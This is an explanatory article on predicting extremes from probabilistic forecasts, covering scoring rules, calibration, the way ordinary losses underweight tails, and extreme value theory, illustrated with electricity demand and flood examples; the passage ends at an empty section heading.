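# Predicting extremes from probabilistic forecasts: how tails are modelled, why ordinary losses neglect them, and how they are checked

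## What does a probabilistic forecast say about extremes?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every value an uncertain quantity might take, instead of a single best guess. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain and wind, hydrologists for river levels, and grid operators for electricity demand. Extremes are the rare values at the far end of the distribution, such as a river level high enough to overtop a levee, or demand on a cold evening that exceeds what power stations can supply. They cause much of the damage, and forecasters have the least data on them. To predict extremes, forecasters use extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample), regression and, increasingly, neural networks. They also need a way to check whether a stated probability of one in two hundred was accurate, which is difficult because the event rarely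 happens.

### One evening's demand

Suppose a country's power stations can supply 50 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. Tomorrow will be cold, and the forecast for peak demand is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 45 GW and a standard deviation of 2 GW. These numbers are invented, but their scale is roughly that of Britain, where the grid operator, NESO, recorded a peak national demand of 47.3 GW in the winter of 2025/26, the highest since March 2018. Real demand need not follow a bell curve, especially at its extremes.

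That distribution is the *predictive distribution*. Its *cumulative distribution function*, F, gives the probability that the peak will be at or below any value x. Here F(50) is 0.9938, so the *exceedance probability*, the chance that demand will exceed capacity, is 1 − F(50) = 0.0062, or 0.62%. A *quantile* is the value at which F reaches a given probability. The 0.99 quantile is 49.65 GW, which demand should exceed one time in a hundred, and the 0.999 quantile is 51.2 GW. The part of the distribution above a high threshold, such as 50 GW, is the *tail*, and the rest is the *bulk*.

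In practice capacity is uncertain too. Elexon's *Loss of Load Probability Calculation Statement* (2019), part of the rulebook of the British electricity market, sets out how the operator works out, for each half-hour, the probability that generation will fall short of demand plus a reserve. The operator does this at noon the day before and repeats it until an hour ahead. The method combines a distribution for conventional power stations with one for wind, and for wind it uses a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, because past forecast errors looked more like that. (Elexon's *Loss of Load Probability Calculation Methodology Statement V3.0* (2024) has since replaced it.)

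### Tomorrow's probability and the long-run frequency

The 0.62% probability applies only to tomorrow. Suppose that over many years winter evening peaks have followed a normal distribution with mean 41 GW and standard deviation 3 GW. Then demand exceeds 50 GW on 0.13% of winter evenings, about one in 740. Both figures are correct, because the long-run frequency averages over cold snaps and mild spells. On a mild evening with a forecast mean of 40 GW, the chance of demand exceeding capacity is below one in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from a few cold evenings.

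Meteorologists call a forecast *climatological* if it uses only the historical record. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on Independence Day with a smoothed version of past 4 July maxima. Such a forecast is the same whether someone makes it a year ahead or the night before.

Return levels describe long-run frequency. If a winter has 150 evenings, demand in the example exceeds 50 GW about once in five winters, so 50 GW is the five-winter *return level* and five winters is its *return period*. The best-known case is the "100-year flood". USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that this is a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. Many people mistakenly think it comes once a century and is less likely for a while after one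 has happened. A house on the edge of that floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). By the same calculation, more than a third of centuries would have no such flood. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between successive "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years over a 98-year record.

A return level is also an estimate, and often a rough one. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS's 90% range for the 1% flood is 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. New buildings and a changing climate can also shift the true value. Return levels are the right tool for deciding how high to build a levee, but deciding what to do tonight requires the probability of a flood given tonight's conditions.

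### Why a small probability matters

The standard way to connect a probability to a decision is the *cost-loss model*, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. Protection costs a user C whether or not an event happens, and averts a loss L if it does. Without protection, the user loses pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. The user should therefore protect whenever p exceeds C/L.

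Suppose the grid operator can pay factories to shut down for the evening, which costs 1 and averts a loss of 200. The threshold is then 1/200, or 0.5%. Tomorrow's forecast probability of 0.62% is above the threshold, so the operator should act. An operator with only the historical record would never act, because the climatological probability is 0.13%.

Suppose the true probability on some day is 1% and the forecast gives 0.1%. The forecast implies an expected loss of 0.2, which is less than the protection cost of 1, so the operator does nothing. The true expected loss is 2. Over a thousand such days, protection would cost 1,000 and going without it would cost about 2,000, so an error of 0.9 percentage points doubles the operator's costs. A much larger error in the bulk, such as a forecast of 40% when the true probability is 60%, would cost this operator nothing, because the operator would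 buy protection at either probability.

The rule can also be stated in terms of quantiles. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 can act whenever the 0.9 quantile is above the threshold. The grid operator needs the 0.995 quantile, which for tomorrow is 50.15 GW, just over capacity.

Richardson collects a few estimates of real cost-loss ratios: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. The example's ratio of 0.005 is lower than any of these, but a blackout also causes greater losses than a failed apple crop. The British market in effect does the same multiplication, since under the 2019 rules the price of scarce reserve is the probability of a shortfall times an administrative value of lost load.

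The rule minimises *average* expense, but a user may care more about avoiding a ruinous month. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Average loss over a month is lowest when the user tolerates false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, whereas a high quantile of the month's total loss is lowest at 23%. A user who fears large losses should therefore act on smaller probabilities than C/L, so the accuracy of those probabilities matters even more.

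### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* assigns a numerical penalty to a forecast based on the observed outcome, so lower scores are better. The table lists the most common scoring rules and the value each takes if tomorrow's peak is y = 47 GW.

| Score | What it scores | Formula | Value at y = 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | a point forecast m (here the mean, 45) | (m − y)² | 4 GW² |
| Pinball loss | a quantile q at level τ (here 49.65, at 0.99) | τ(y − q) if y > q, otherwise (1 − τ)(q − y) | 0.027 GW |
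| Brier score | a probability p of an event (here 0.0062, for exceeding 50) | (p − o)², with o = 1 if the event happens and 0 if not | 0.00004 |
| Log score | the density f of the predictive distribution | −ln f(y) | 2.11 |
| CRPS | the whole distribution F | ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz | 1.20 GW |

Squared error scores only the mean of a forecast, so two forecasts with the same mean and very different tails get the same score. The pinball loss is deliberately asymmetric. At level 0.99, an outcome 1 GW above the forecast quantile incurs 99 times the loss of one 1 GW below it, so the expected loss is lowest when the forecast is the value that demand exceeds one time in a hundred. If the peak had reached 51 GW, the loss would have been 1.33 GW instead of 0.027 GW.

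The log score is a penalty that depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred. It grows without limit as that density approaches zero.

In the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The integrand is therefore the Brier score for the event "demand stays at or below z", and the CRPS integrates it over every threshold z. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) uses this identity to score forecasts of financial losses. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give the closed form σ[s(2Φ(s) − 1) + 2φ(s) − 1/√π], where s = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Here s is 1, which gives the 1.20 GW in the table. For a single-value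 forecast, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes in some distribution gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting that distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = q. The log score is also strictly proper, as is the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean. Squared error and pinball loss are proper but not strictly proper, since many distributions share a mean or a quantile.

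A score can seem plausible and still fail the test. One example is the forecast density at the outcome, without taking its logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a normal distribution can get a better expected score by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around its centre. The score therefore rewards false confidence, which is a serious flaw for anyone interested in tails.

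A proper score can still be insensitive to the errors that matter to a given user. In the case above, where the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the error adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to an unavoidable expected Brier score of 0.0099. The mistake that doubled the operator's bill therefore raises the expected score by less than 1%.

### Calibration

If tomorrow's peak stays below 50 GW, that outcome will be consistent with both a 0.62% and a 0.1% forecast probability of exceeding that level. Errors are easier to detect when the forecast probability is high. On 22 November 2022, the published probability of a shortfall in Britain between 18:00 and 18:30 reached 99%, and Current±'s *Loss of Load Probability forecast to hit 99%* quoted an analyst who thought margins were healthier than they appeared. An evening without a shortfall is strong evidence against a 99% forecast but almost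 no evidence about a 0.62% forecast, which takes many evenings to check.

*Calibration* is agreement, over many forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The usual check for whole distributions is the *probability integral transform*, or PIT, which evaluates each forecast's distribution function F at the outcome Y. If tomorrow's peak is 47 GW, for example, the PIT value is F(47) = 0.84. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of outcomes fall at or below their forecast's 0.1 quantile, a fifth at or below the 0.2 quantile, and so on. The PIT values should therefore be uniform between 0 and 1, which gives a flat histogram. If the forecasts are too narrow, the values pile up near 0 and 1.

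A flat histogram is necessary but is weak evidence that a forecast is good. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes and four forecasters. One knew the true distribution each time, one always issued the climatological distribution, and two made deliberate errors that cancelled out. All four histograms were essentially flat. In the demand example, a forecaster who issues the same curve every evening, with mean 41 and standard deviation 3, would pass the PIT check but would never warn that a particular evening was riskier than usual.

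That forecaster lacks *sharpness*, the concentration of the predictive distribution. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated. Proper scores account for both sharpness and calibration. The expected CRPS of a correct normal forecast is σ/√π, so the average CRPS is 1.13 GW for the forecaster who uses the day's conditions and 1.69 GW for the climatological one.

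### Ensembles, post-processing and training

Weather forecasters usually represent F with an *ensemble*, a set of simulations of the atmosphere run from slightly different starting points. AI weather models can also produce ensembles, and *GenCast* (2023) describes one and uses the cost-loss model to evaluate its forecasts of extreme weather. The probability of an event is the share of ensemble members in which it happens, a rule that *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies to heavy rain up to six hours ahead. This estimate is coarse for rare events. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, which doesn't help an operator whose threshold is 0.5%. In Richardson's idealised calculations for an event with a frequency of 1%, users with low cost-loss ratios could still benefit from ensembles of several hundred members. Seasonal electricity planning also uses simulation. NESO's *Winter Outlook*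 (2026) draws on thousands of potential outcomes and gives an expected margin of 5.9 GW, about 9.5% above peak demand.

Ensembles also tend to be too narrow, because they capture only some of the sources of uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts from the first half of 2000, and the matching observations, for a five-member University of Washington ensemble that predicted sea-level pressure 48 hours ahead. The typical error of the ensemble mean was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread of the members was only 2.13 millibars. The remedy is *post-processing*, a statistical correction learned from past forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery used a simple version, a normal curve centred on the ensemble mean with a standard deviation r times that of the ensemble. The "inflation factor" r was the same for every forecast.

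A score used to choose r is called a *training loss*, and the modeller picks the parameters that give the lowest average penalty on past data. This differs from the use described so far, where an *evaluation score* compares finished forecasts, ideally on data that were not used to build them. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) discuss both uses in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and note that training with the log score is the classical method of maximum likelihood.

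If the family of curves contains the true distribution, optimising any strictly proper score will recover it, given enough data. Usually the family does not contain it, and the model is *misspecified*. Different scores then lead to different parameters. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting forecasts are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

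For the pressure data, the best value of r was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. (Under two improper scores it was 0.05 and 0.02, which would make the forecasts nearly certain.) Gneiting and Raftery attribute the log score's high value to its harsh penalty when the ensemble members agreed closely and were wrong. The two normal curves are not so different in the bulk, but the chance of a pressure more than five ensemble standard deviations above the ensemble mean is 0.1% with r = 1.62 and 1.9% with r = 2.41. A user who takes protective action when the chance exceeds 0.5% would act on the second forecast but not the first, although both came from the same ensemble and observations, and both values of r were chosen with a proper score.

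## Why do ordinary losses neglect the tail?

A model can have a low average loss and a poor tail for four reasons. Squared error evaluates only a forecast's mean. The Brier score and the CRPS measure absolute errors in probability, which are tiny in the tail. Data sets contain few extreme outcomes. And if a model has the wrong shape, the best average score comes from fitting the bulk of the distribution. More data solves only some of these problems.

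### Squared error targets the mean

Let m be the true mean of Y given everything the forecaster knows, and let g be any forecast based on the same information. Then

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

The first term on the right is noise that no forecast can remove, and the second is zero only when g equals m. A model trained on squared error therefore moves towards the conditional mean. Other point losses have other targets, such as the median for absolute error (*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, 2009).

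Suppose Y is the sum of a forecastable part X with variance 0.8 and independent noise with variance 0.2, both normal with mean zero. The best forecast under squared error is X. On days when Y is 3, X averages only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, because some of the extreme value came from noise. The outcome exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, while the forecast exceeds it with probability 0.0004, about 30% of the true rate. At a threshold of 4, the ratio falls to about one eighth.

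This forecast is correct as a mean, because the outcome averages 3 on days when X is 3. But it is a mistake to treat a series of means as a series of plausible outcomes, for instance by counting how often a predicted river level passes the top of a levee.

Stretching the forecasts corrects how often they exceed a high threshold but increases their mean squared error. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, show that least-squares predictions have a standard deviation equal to that of the observations multiplied by the correlation between the two, which is 0.894 in the example. They study an alternative that maximises the Kling-Gupta efficiency, a measure hydrologists use to score the match in mean, spread and correlation. This method scales the regression slopes until the predictions vary as much as the observations, which in the example means multiplying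 X by 1.118. The forecast then exceeds 3 exactly as often as the outcome does, but the mean squared error rises from 0.200 to 0.211, and on days when the forecast is 3 the outcome averages only 2.68. Unless single-number forecasts are perfect, they cannot both equal the average outcome on the days they are issued and vary as much as the outcomes do.

Noise in the inputs has a similar effect. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) analyses models that infer the properties of stars from their spectra. Linear regression shrinks its predictions by a factor of 1/(1 + (σ_x/σ_range)²), where σ_x is the standard deviation of the measurement error and σ_range is that of the true input. The predictions shrink by 1% when σ_range is ten times σ_x and by 50% when the two are equal. Ting's simulations used evenly spread inputs and exact training labels, so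 the shrinkage did not come from a shortage of extreme examples, and a larger training set would not have reduced it. The same kind of shrinkage affects AI weather models trained on squared error.

### The CRPS measures absolute errors in probability

A full predictive distribution avoids the confusion between means and outcomes, but the score can still give its tail very little weight. The CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds z, and an error in a probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of that error. If the true distribution function is G and the forecast is F, the expected excess CRPS, meaning the amount above a perfect forecast's, is therefore

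E[CRPS(F, Y)] − E[CRPS(G, Y)] = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz.

Far into the tail, F and G are both close to 1. Their difference is small even if the forecast exceedance probability is wrong by a factor of ten, and squaring makes it smaller still. The log score puts the same errors in a different order:

| True probability | Forecast probability | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
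| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

The Brier score penalizes the slight error about an even chance roughly 500 times as much as the tenfold error about a rare event, whereas the log score penalizes the tenfold error nearly twice as much as the slight one.

In the electricity example, the CRPS barely changes when a forecast greatly understates the tail. Suppose one forecast for tomorrow's peak is exactly right, and a second is identical except that every exceedance probability above 50 GW is divided by ten and the removed probability is placed at 50 GW. With the second forecast, the stated chance of exceeding capacity is 0.062% instead of 0.62%, so an operator who acts when that chance reaches 0.5% would do nothing. Yet its expected CRPS is only about 0.00001 GW higher than the correct forecast's 1.13 GW. Shifting the whole correct curve by 9 megawatts, or 0.02% of demand, would raise the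 expected CRPS by the same amount.

Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, describe a data centre whose power load surges 5% of the time. A forecast that follows the ordinary load closely but misses the surges can get a better average score than one that captures the surges but is noisy otherwise. They also tested whether standard scores could identify the most useful model for setting the capacity of a cloud-computing system. The pinball loss did so in all 20 trials and the CRPS in none. On a task about choosing investments, both failed every time. The usefulness of a score therefore depends heavily on the decision being made. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that a small difference in score need not mean similar tails.

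### Why the log score reverses the order

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a general explanation. For a forecast close to the true probability p, the excess penalty is about half the squared error times a factor that depends on the score. The factor is always 2 for the Brier score, but for the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which rises from 4 at p = 0.5 to about 1,000 at p = 0.001.

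This approximation only works for small errors. If a forecast gives a rare event a tenth of its true probability p, the exact excess log score is about 1.4p. The log score depends on the ratio between the forecast and true probabilities, but the excess still shrinks as the event gets rarer, because the large penalty applies only when the event happens. The excess Brier score is 0.81p², which shrinks much faster.

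The low weight matters most when one score adds up errors from the tail and the bulk. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the mean and variance of the difference between two forecasts' scores. Applied to the table, they imply that the average score difference between forecasting 0.52 and 0.50 reaches twice its standard error after about 10,000 forecasts under either score. The tenfold tail error needs about 20,000 forecasts under the Brier score and 11,000 under the log score. The tail error alone is therefore not much harder to detect, but the bulk error hides it in a combined Brier score or CRPS.

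Serafini and colleagues also consider an event with a true probability of 0.001, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast above twice the true probability, such as 0.0021, although anyone who relied on the zero would never prepare. The log score gives the forecast of zero an infinite expected penalty.

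The Brier score is strictly proper, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore goes too far in concluding, from similar examples, that the score encourages forecasts of zero and that nobody should use it to calibrate forecasts. Problems arise when every available forecast is wrong, as is usually the case.

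### What an unbounded penalty costs

The log score's sensitivity to the tail also makes it sensitive to bad data. For a normal forecast, the derivative of each score with respect to the standard deviation σ shows how one outcome affects the fitted spread. If the outcome lies s standard deviations from the mean, the derivative is 2φ(s) − 1/√π for the CRPS and (1 − s²)/σ for the log score. A negative value means a wider forecast would have scored better.

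The CRPS's derivative with respect to σ is about −0.56 whether the outcome is three or ten standard deviations out. With σ = 2, the log score's derivative is −4 at three standard deviations and −49.5 at ten. This fits the sea-level pressure forecasts described earlier, where fitting with the log score inflated the ensemble's spread much more than fitting with the CRPS did. The log score responds just as strongly to an outlier from a broken sensor, where that response is harmful, as to one from a real storm, where it is helpful.

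*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) lists this sensitivity to outliers as a drawback of the log score. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) compared prediction methods on simulated data and found much larger error bars under the log score in some conditions, because certain methods issued extreme probabilities. The conclusions were still largely the same as under the Brier score. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) instead prefers the log score for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities.

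Modellers often limit the penalty so that it cannot be infinite, but the limit can remove the incentive to forecast the tail. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 for the realised outcome as 0.001. With this floor the score is no longer proper. A forecaster who reports zero for a very rare event scores slightly better than an honest forecaster each time the event fails to happen, and is penalised no more when it does happen. Under this formula, zero is the best report for any event with a probability below about 0.0027, or one in 370.

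Another option is to clip the forecast before scoring it, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does at one in a million. This caps the penalty at 13.8, and a forecaster gains nothing by reporting zero instead of the true probability. However, all probabilities below one in a million receive the same score.

### One exceedance in three years

The pinball loss at a high level gives the tail enough weight, but few outcomes fall there. At level 0.999, it penalises an outcome above the predicted quantile 999 times as much as one equally far below it. Three years of daily data contain 1,095 values, of which on average only 1.1 exceed the true 0.999 quantile. If the days are independent, about a third of such records contain no exceedance.

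Suppose k of n outcomes lie above a candidate quantile q. Raising q slightly adds 1 − τ to the loss for each outcome below it and subtracts τ for each outcome above it, so the slope of the total loss is

(n − k)(1 − τ) − kτ = n(1 − τ) − k.

Here the slope is 1.095 − k, where k is the number of outcomes above q. It is positive when k is 0 or 1, so lowering q reduces the loss, and negative when k is 2 or more. The loss is therefore smallest when q equals the value of the second-highest day on record. This would still be true if the highest day had been 1 GW or 10 GW higher, because the slope depends only on how many outcomes exceed q.

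At level 0.9995, the expected number of exceedances is 0.55, and the minimum moves to the highest day on record, where it stays for every higher level. *Extreme Quantile Regression with Deep Learning* (Richards and Huser, 2024) demonstrates this with samples of 1,000 values from four distributions with increasingly heavy tails, repeated 10,000 times. The estimates were reasonable up to the 0.999 quantile, but beyond that they stopped rising while the true quantiles continued to increase.

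Even where the data contain a few exceedances, the estimate is noisy. The standard error of a sample quantile is roughly √(τ(1 − τ)/n) divided by the density at the quantile, and *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) stresses that a low density makes it large. If forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 GW, three years of daily data give a standard error of 0.08 GW for the median and about 0.57 GW for the 0.999 quantile. (The formula is itself unreliable with so few exceedances.)

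Pasche and Engelke (2022) explain in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* that predictors such as temperature do not remove the limit, because the model still minimises the same loss over the same outcomes. Predictors can also make the shortage of exceedances worse. The grid operator needs the 0.995 quantile for very cold evenings. If a tenth of the 450 evenings in three winters are that cold, the expected number of exceedances among them is about 0.2. A model can use information from milder evenings, but only by assuming something about how the tail changes with temperature.

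Neural networks usually learn from small random batches. A batch of 64 days has a 94% chance of containing no value above the 0.999 quantile. Most updates therefore lower the estimate slightly, and an occasional one raises it about 15 times as far. The slope of the loss also jumps where forecast and outcome coincide, which makes training harder. *ConquerNet* (2026), a method for quantile regression with neural networks, smooths out the jump. This helps the optimisation but adds no extreme observations. Several forecasting benchmarks avoid the difficulty by scoring no quantile level above 0.9.

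### A model with the wrong shape

Even unlimited data would not help a model that cannot represent the tail. Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 on 95% of days and 3 on the remaining 5%, which are unsettled. The forecaster cannot tell the two kinds of day apart and fits a single normal curve with mean zero to an infinite record of errors.

Under the log score, the best variance is the average squared error, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4, so σ is 1.18. Under the CRPS, the derivative above must average zero, which gives σ = 1.06.

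| Distribution | Probability of an error above 1 | Probability of an error above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 16.9% | 0.46% |
| Normal curve with the best CRPS | 17.2% | 0.008% |
| Normal curve with the best log score | 19.9% | 0.036% |
| Normal curve with σ = 1.54 | 25.7% | 0.46% |

The curve with the best CRPS is almost right about ordinary errors but understates the chance of an error above 4 by a factor of nearly 60. The curve with the best log score fits the bulk less well and still understates that chance by a factor of about 13. A normal curve wide enough to match the tail (last row) scores worse because it is badly wrong on ordinary days, which make up most of the average.

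### Sharp and flat forecasts

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that common scores differ systematically in the errors they penalise less. Let G_σ be the true distribution G stretched by a factor σ, and let d be the excess CRPS from the integral above. Swapping forecast and truth leaves d unchanged, and stretching both by σ multiplies it by σ. Hence

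d(G_σ, G) = d(G, G_σ) = σ × d(G_{1/σ}, G).

A forecast with twice the true spread therefore has exactly twice the excess CRPS of one with half the true spread. In the demand example, where the true standard deviation is 2 GW, the excess is 0.18 GW for a forecast with a standard deviation of 4 GW and 0.09 GW for one with a standard deviation of 1 GW. But the narrow forecast gives a one in 3.5 million chance of exceeding capacity, when the true chance is one in 160. The wide forecast gives a chance of about one in nine, which would lead to a lot of unnecessary protection but no unprotected shortfall. The wide forecast has the lower excess log score, 0.32 against 0.81.

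Whether the log score favours wide forecasts depends on the distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, when only the scale is wrong, the score penalizes forecasts that are too narrow more than those that are too wide in the normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma families, among others. For the inverse gamma family, it penalizes forecasts that are too wide more heavily, and for the Cauchy distribution it penalizes both errors equally.

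They found the expected pattern in real forecasts. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead. Among ten leading forecasters, the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and none ranked lower. The four with the narrowest distributions ranked an average of 1.75 places lower under the log score than under the CRPS, and none ranked higher. The COVIDhub-ensemble, a combined forecast, came first under both scores.

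The M5 Uncertainty Competition asked teams to forecast nine quantiles of retail sales. Among the 50 leading teams whose forecasts the organisers published, wide forecasts again ranked better under the log score and narrow ones under the CRPS. Both data sets contain only quantiles, so the researchers had to construct densities from them to calculate the log score, and the results may depend partly on how they did so. The M5 organisers had also selected the 50 teams using a version of the pinball loss. Still, the direction of the difference agrees with the theory in both data sets.

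A third test used simulated summer temperature maxima from 30 climate models. Wherever a model's distribution was too wide, the researchers made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average excess CRPS improved for all 30 models. Wherever it was too narrow, they made it too wide, and the average excess log score improved for all 30.

### What a correct model changes

Ordinary scores can still work when the model is correct and there is enough data. The true parameters then give the best fit in both the bulk and the tail, so the tail's low weight no longer matters. Wessel and colleagues therefore call the choice of strictly proper score largely insignificant in that case.

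A correct model can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example learns to recognise the unsettled days and fits a separate normal curve to them. Three years contain about 55 such days, enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 10%. An error above 9 occurs about once in 40 years, so the record will probably contain none. Yet even if the estimated standard deviation is off by 10%, the implied probability of such an error is within a factor of about three of the truth. Nearly all the information behind this estimate comes from moderate errors on unsettled days, so it relies on the errors on those days following the normal curve out to three standard deviations, and 55 days are too few to check that.

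## How can a tail be estimated beyond the largest value on record?

A 50-year river record probably contains no 500-year flood, and minimising the pinball loss cannot extrapolate beyond the highest flow on record. Extrapolating requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory provides a mathematical justification for one such assumption, by showing that under fairly weak conditions the largest values of very different quantities approximately follow the same small family of curves. Statisticians fit a curve from that family to only the largest observations, then extend it past the data.

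### Two limit theorems

The older theorem concerns *block maxima*, such as the highest flow in each year. Let M be the largest of n independent values from the same distribution. M tends to grow with n, so the theorem considers (M − b)/a, where the constants b and a > 0 may depend on n. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett (1928) and Boris Gnedenko (1943) showed that if this rescaled maximum converges to any distribution other than a single point, the limit must be a *generalised extreme value distribution* (GEV):

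G(z) = exp{−(1 + ξ(z − μ)/τ)^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ is a location, τ a scale and ξ the *shape parameter*. The inner bracket is set to zero wherever it would be negative. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp(−(z − μ)/τ)}, the Gumbel distribution.

The exponential distribution with mean 1 shows how such a limit arises. Each of n independent values exceeds ln n + z with probability e^(−z)/n, so all of them stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. In general, the maximum over a long period is also the largest of the maxima over its parts, just as the highest flow of a decade is the largest of ten annual maxima. Any limit must therefore keep its form when one takes the maximum of several draws from it, and only the GEV family does.

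August Balkema and Laurens de Haan (1974) and James Pickands (1975) proved the second theorem, which concerns the amount by which a value Y exceeds a high threshold u. For large u,

P(Y − u > x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or exp(−x/σ) when ξ = 0. This is the *generalised Pareto distribution* (GPD), and its use is known as the *peaks-over-threshold* method. The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV. The scale σ depends on the threshold: if the GPD holds exactly above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(v − u).

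The sign of ξ determines the type of tail:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Exceedance probabilities fall like a power of x, and there is no upper limit. The Pareto and Student t distributions have such tails.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, as for the normal, lognormal and gamma distributions.
- If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u − σ/ξ. The uniform distribution is a simple case.

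*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) treats shape parameters between −0.5 and 0.25 as reasonable for temperature, wind speed and rainfall.

Both theorems need the same condition on how return levels grow, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) note in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Let b(t) be the level that one value in t exceeds. Then for some positive function a(t), the ratio (b(ty) − b(t))/a(t) must approach (y^ξ − 1)/ξ as t increases. At ξ = 0, each tenfold increase in the return period eventually adds about the same amount to the return level. At ξ = 0.2, each adds 1.58 times as much as the last, and at ξ = −0.2 only 0.63 times as much. Most textbook continuous distributions satisfy the condition. It fails for Poisson counts, because they move in whole steps, and for a distribution with P(Y > y) = 1/ln y, whose tail is heavier than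 any power law.

### The 100-year flood

Suppose a river exceeds 500 cubic metres a second in three independent floods a year, and the excesses follow a GPD with scale 100. With λ exceedances a year, the river rises above a level x at a yearly rate of λ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this rate to 1/T gives the T-year return level:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)((λT)^ξ − 1), or u + σ ln(λT) when ξ = 0.

For the 100-year flood, λT is 300. With a shape of 0.2, 300^0.2 is 3.129, so the level is 500 + 500 × 2.129, or about 1,565.

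| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 599 | 610 | 623 |
| 10 years | 747 | 840 | 987 |
| 100 years | 840 | 1,070 | 1,565 |
| 1,000 years | 899 | 1,301 | 2,480 |

The three curves are almost identical for floods that happen every year, but the highest 100-year level is nearly double the lowest. Suppose engineers assume a shape of zero and build a levee to hold 1,070. If the true shape is 0.2, the river will overtop it about once in 15 years. If it is −0.2, no flood can exceed 1,000, so the levee is higher than it needs to be.

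The GPD describes only the sizes of the floods, so the method also needs a model for their number, usually a Poisson distribution. *On a risk model with tree-structured Poisson Markov random field frequency* (2024) uses this combination for extreme rainfall. Under the Poisson model, the chance that a year passes without a flood above x is exp(−rate), where the rate is the expected number of such floods per year. This is the GEV formula for the annual maximum, so the two approaches describe the same tail, but 30 years of data give about 90 exceedances and only 30 annual maxima.

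### Fitting the tail to a record

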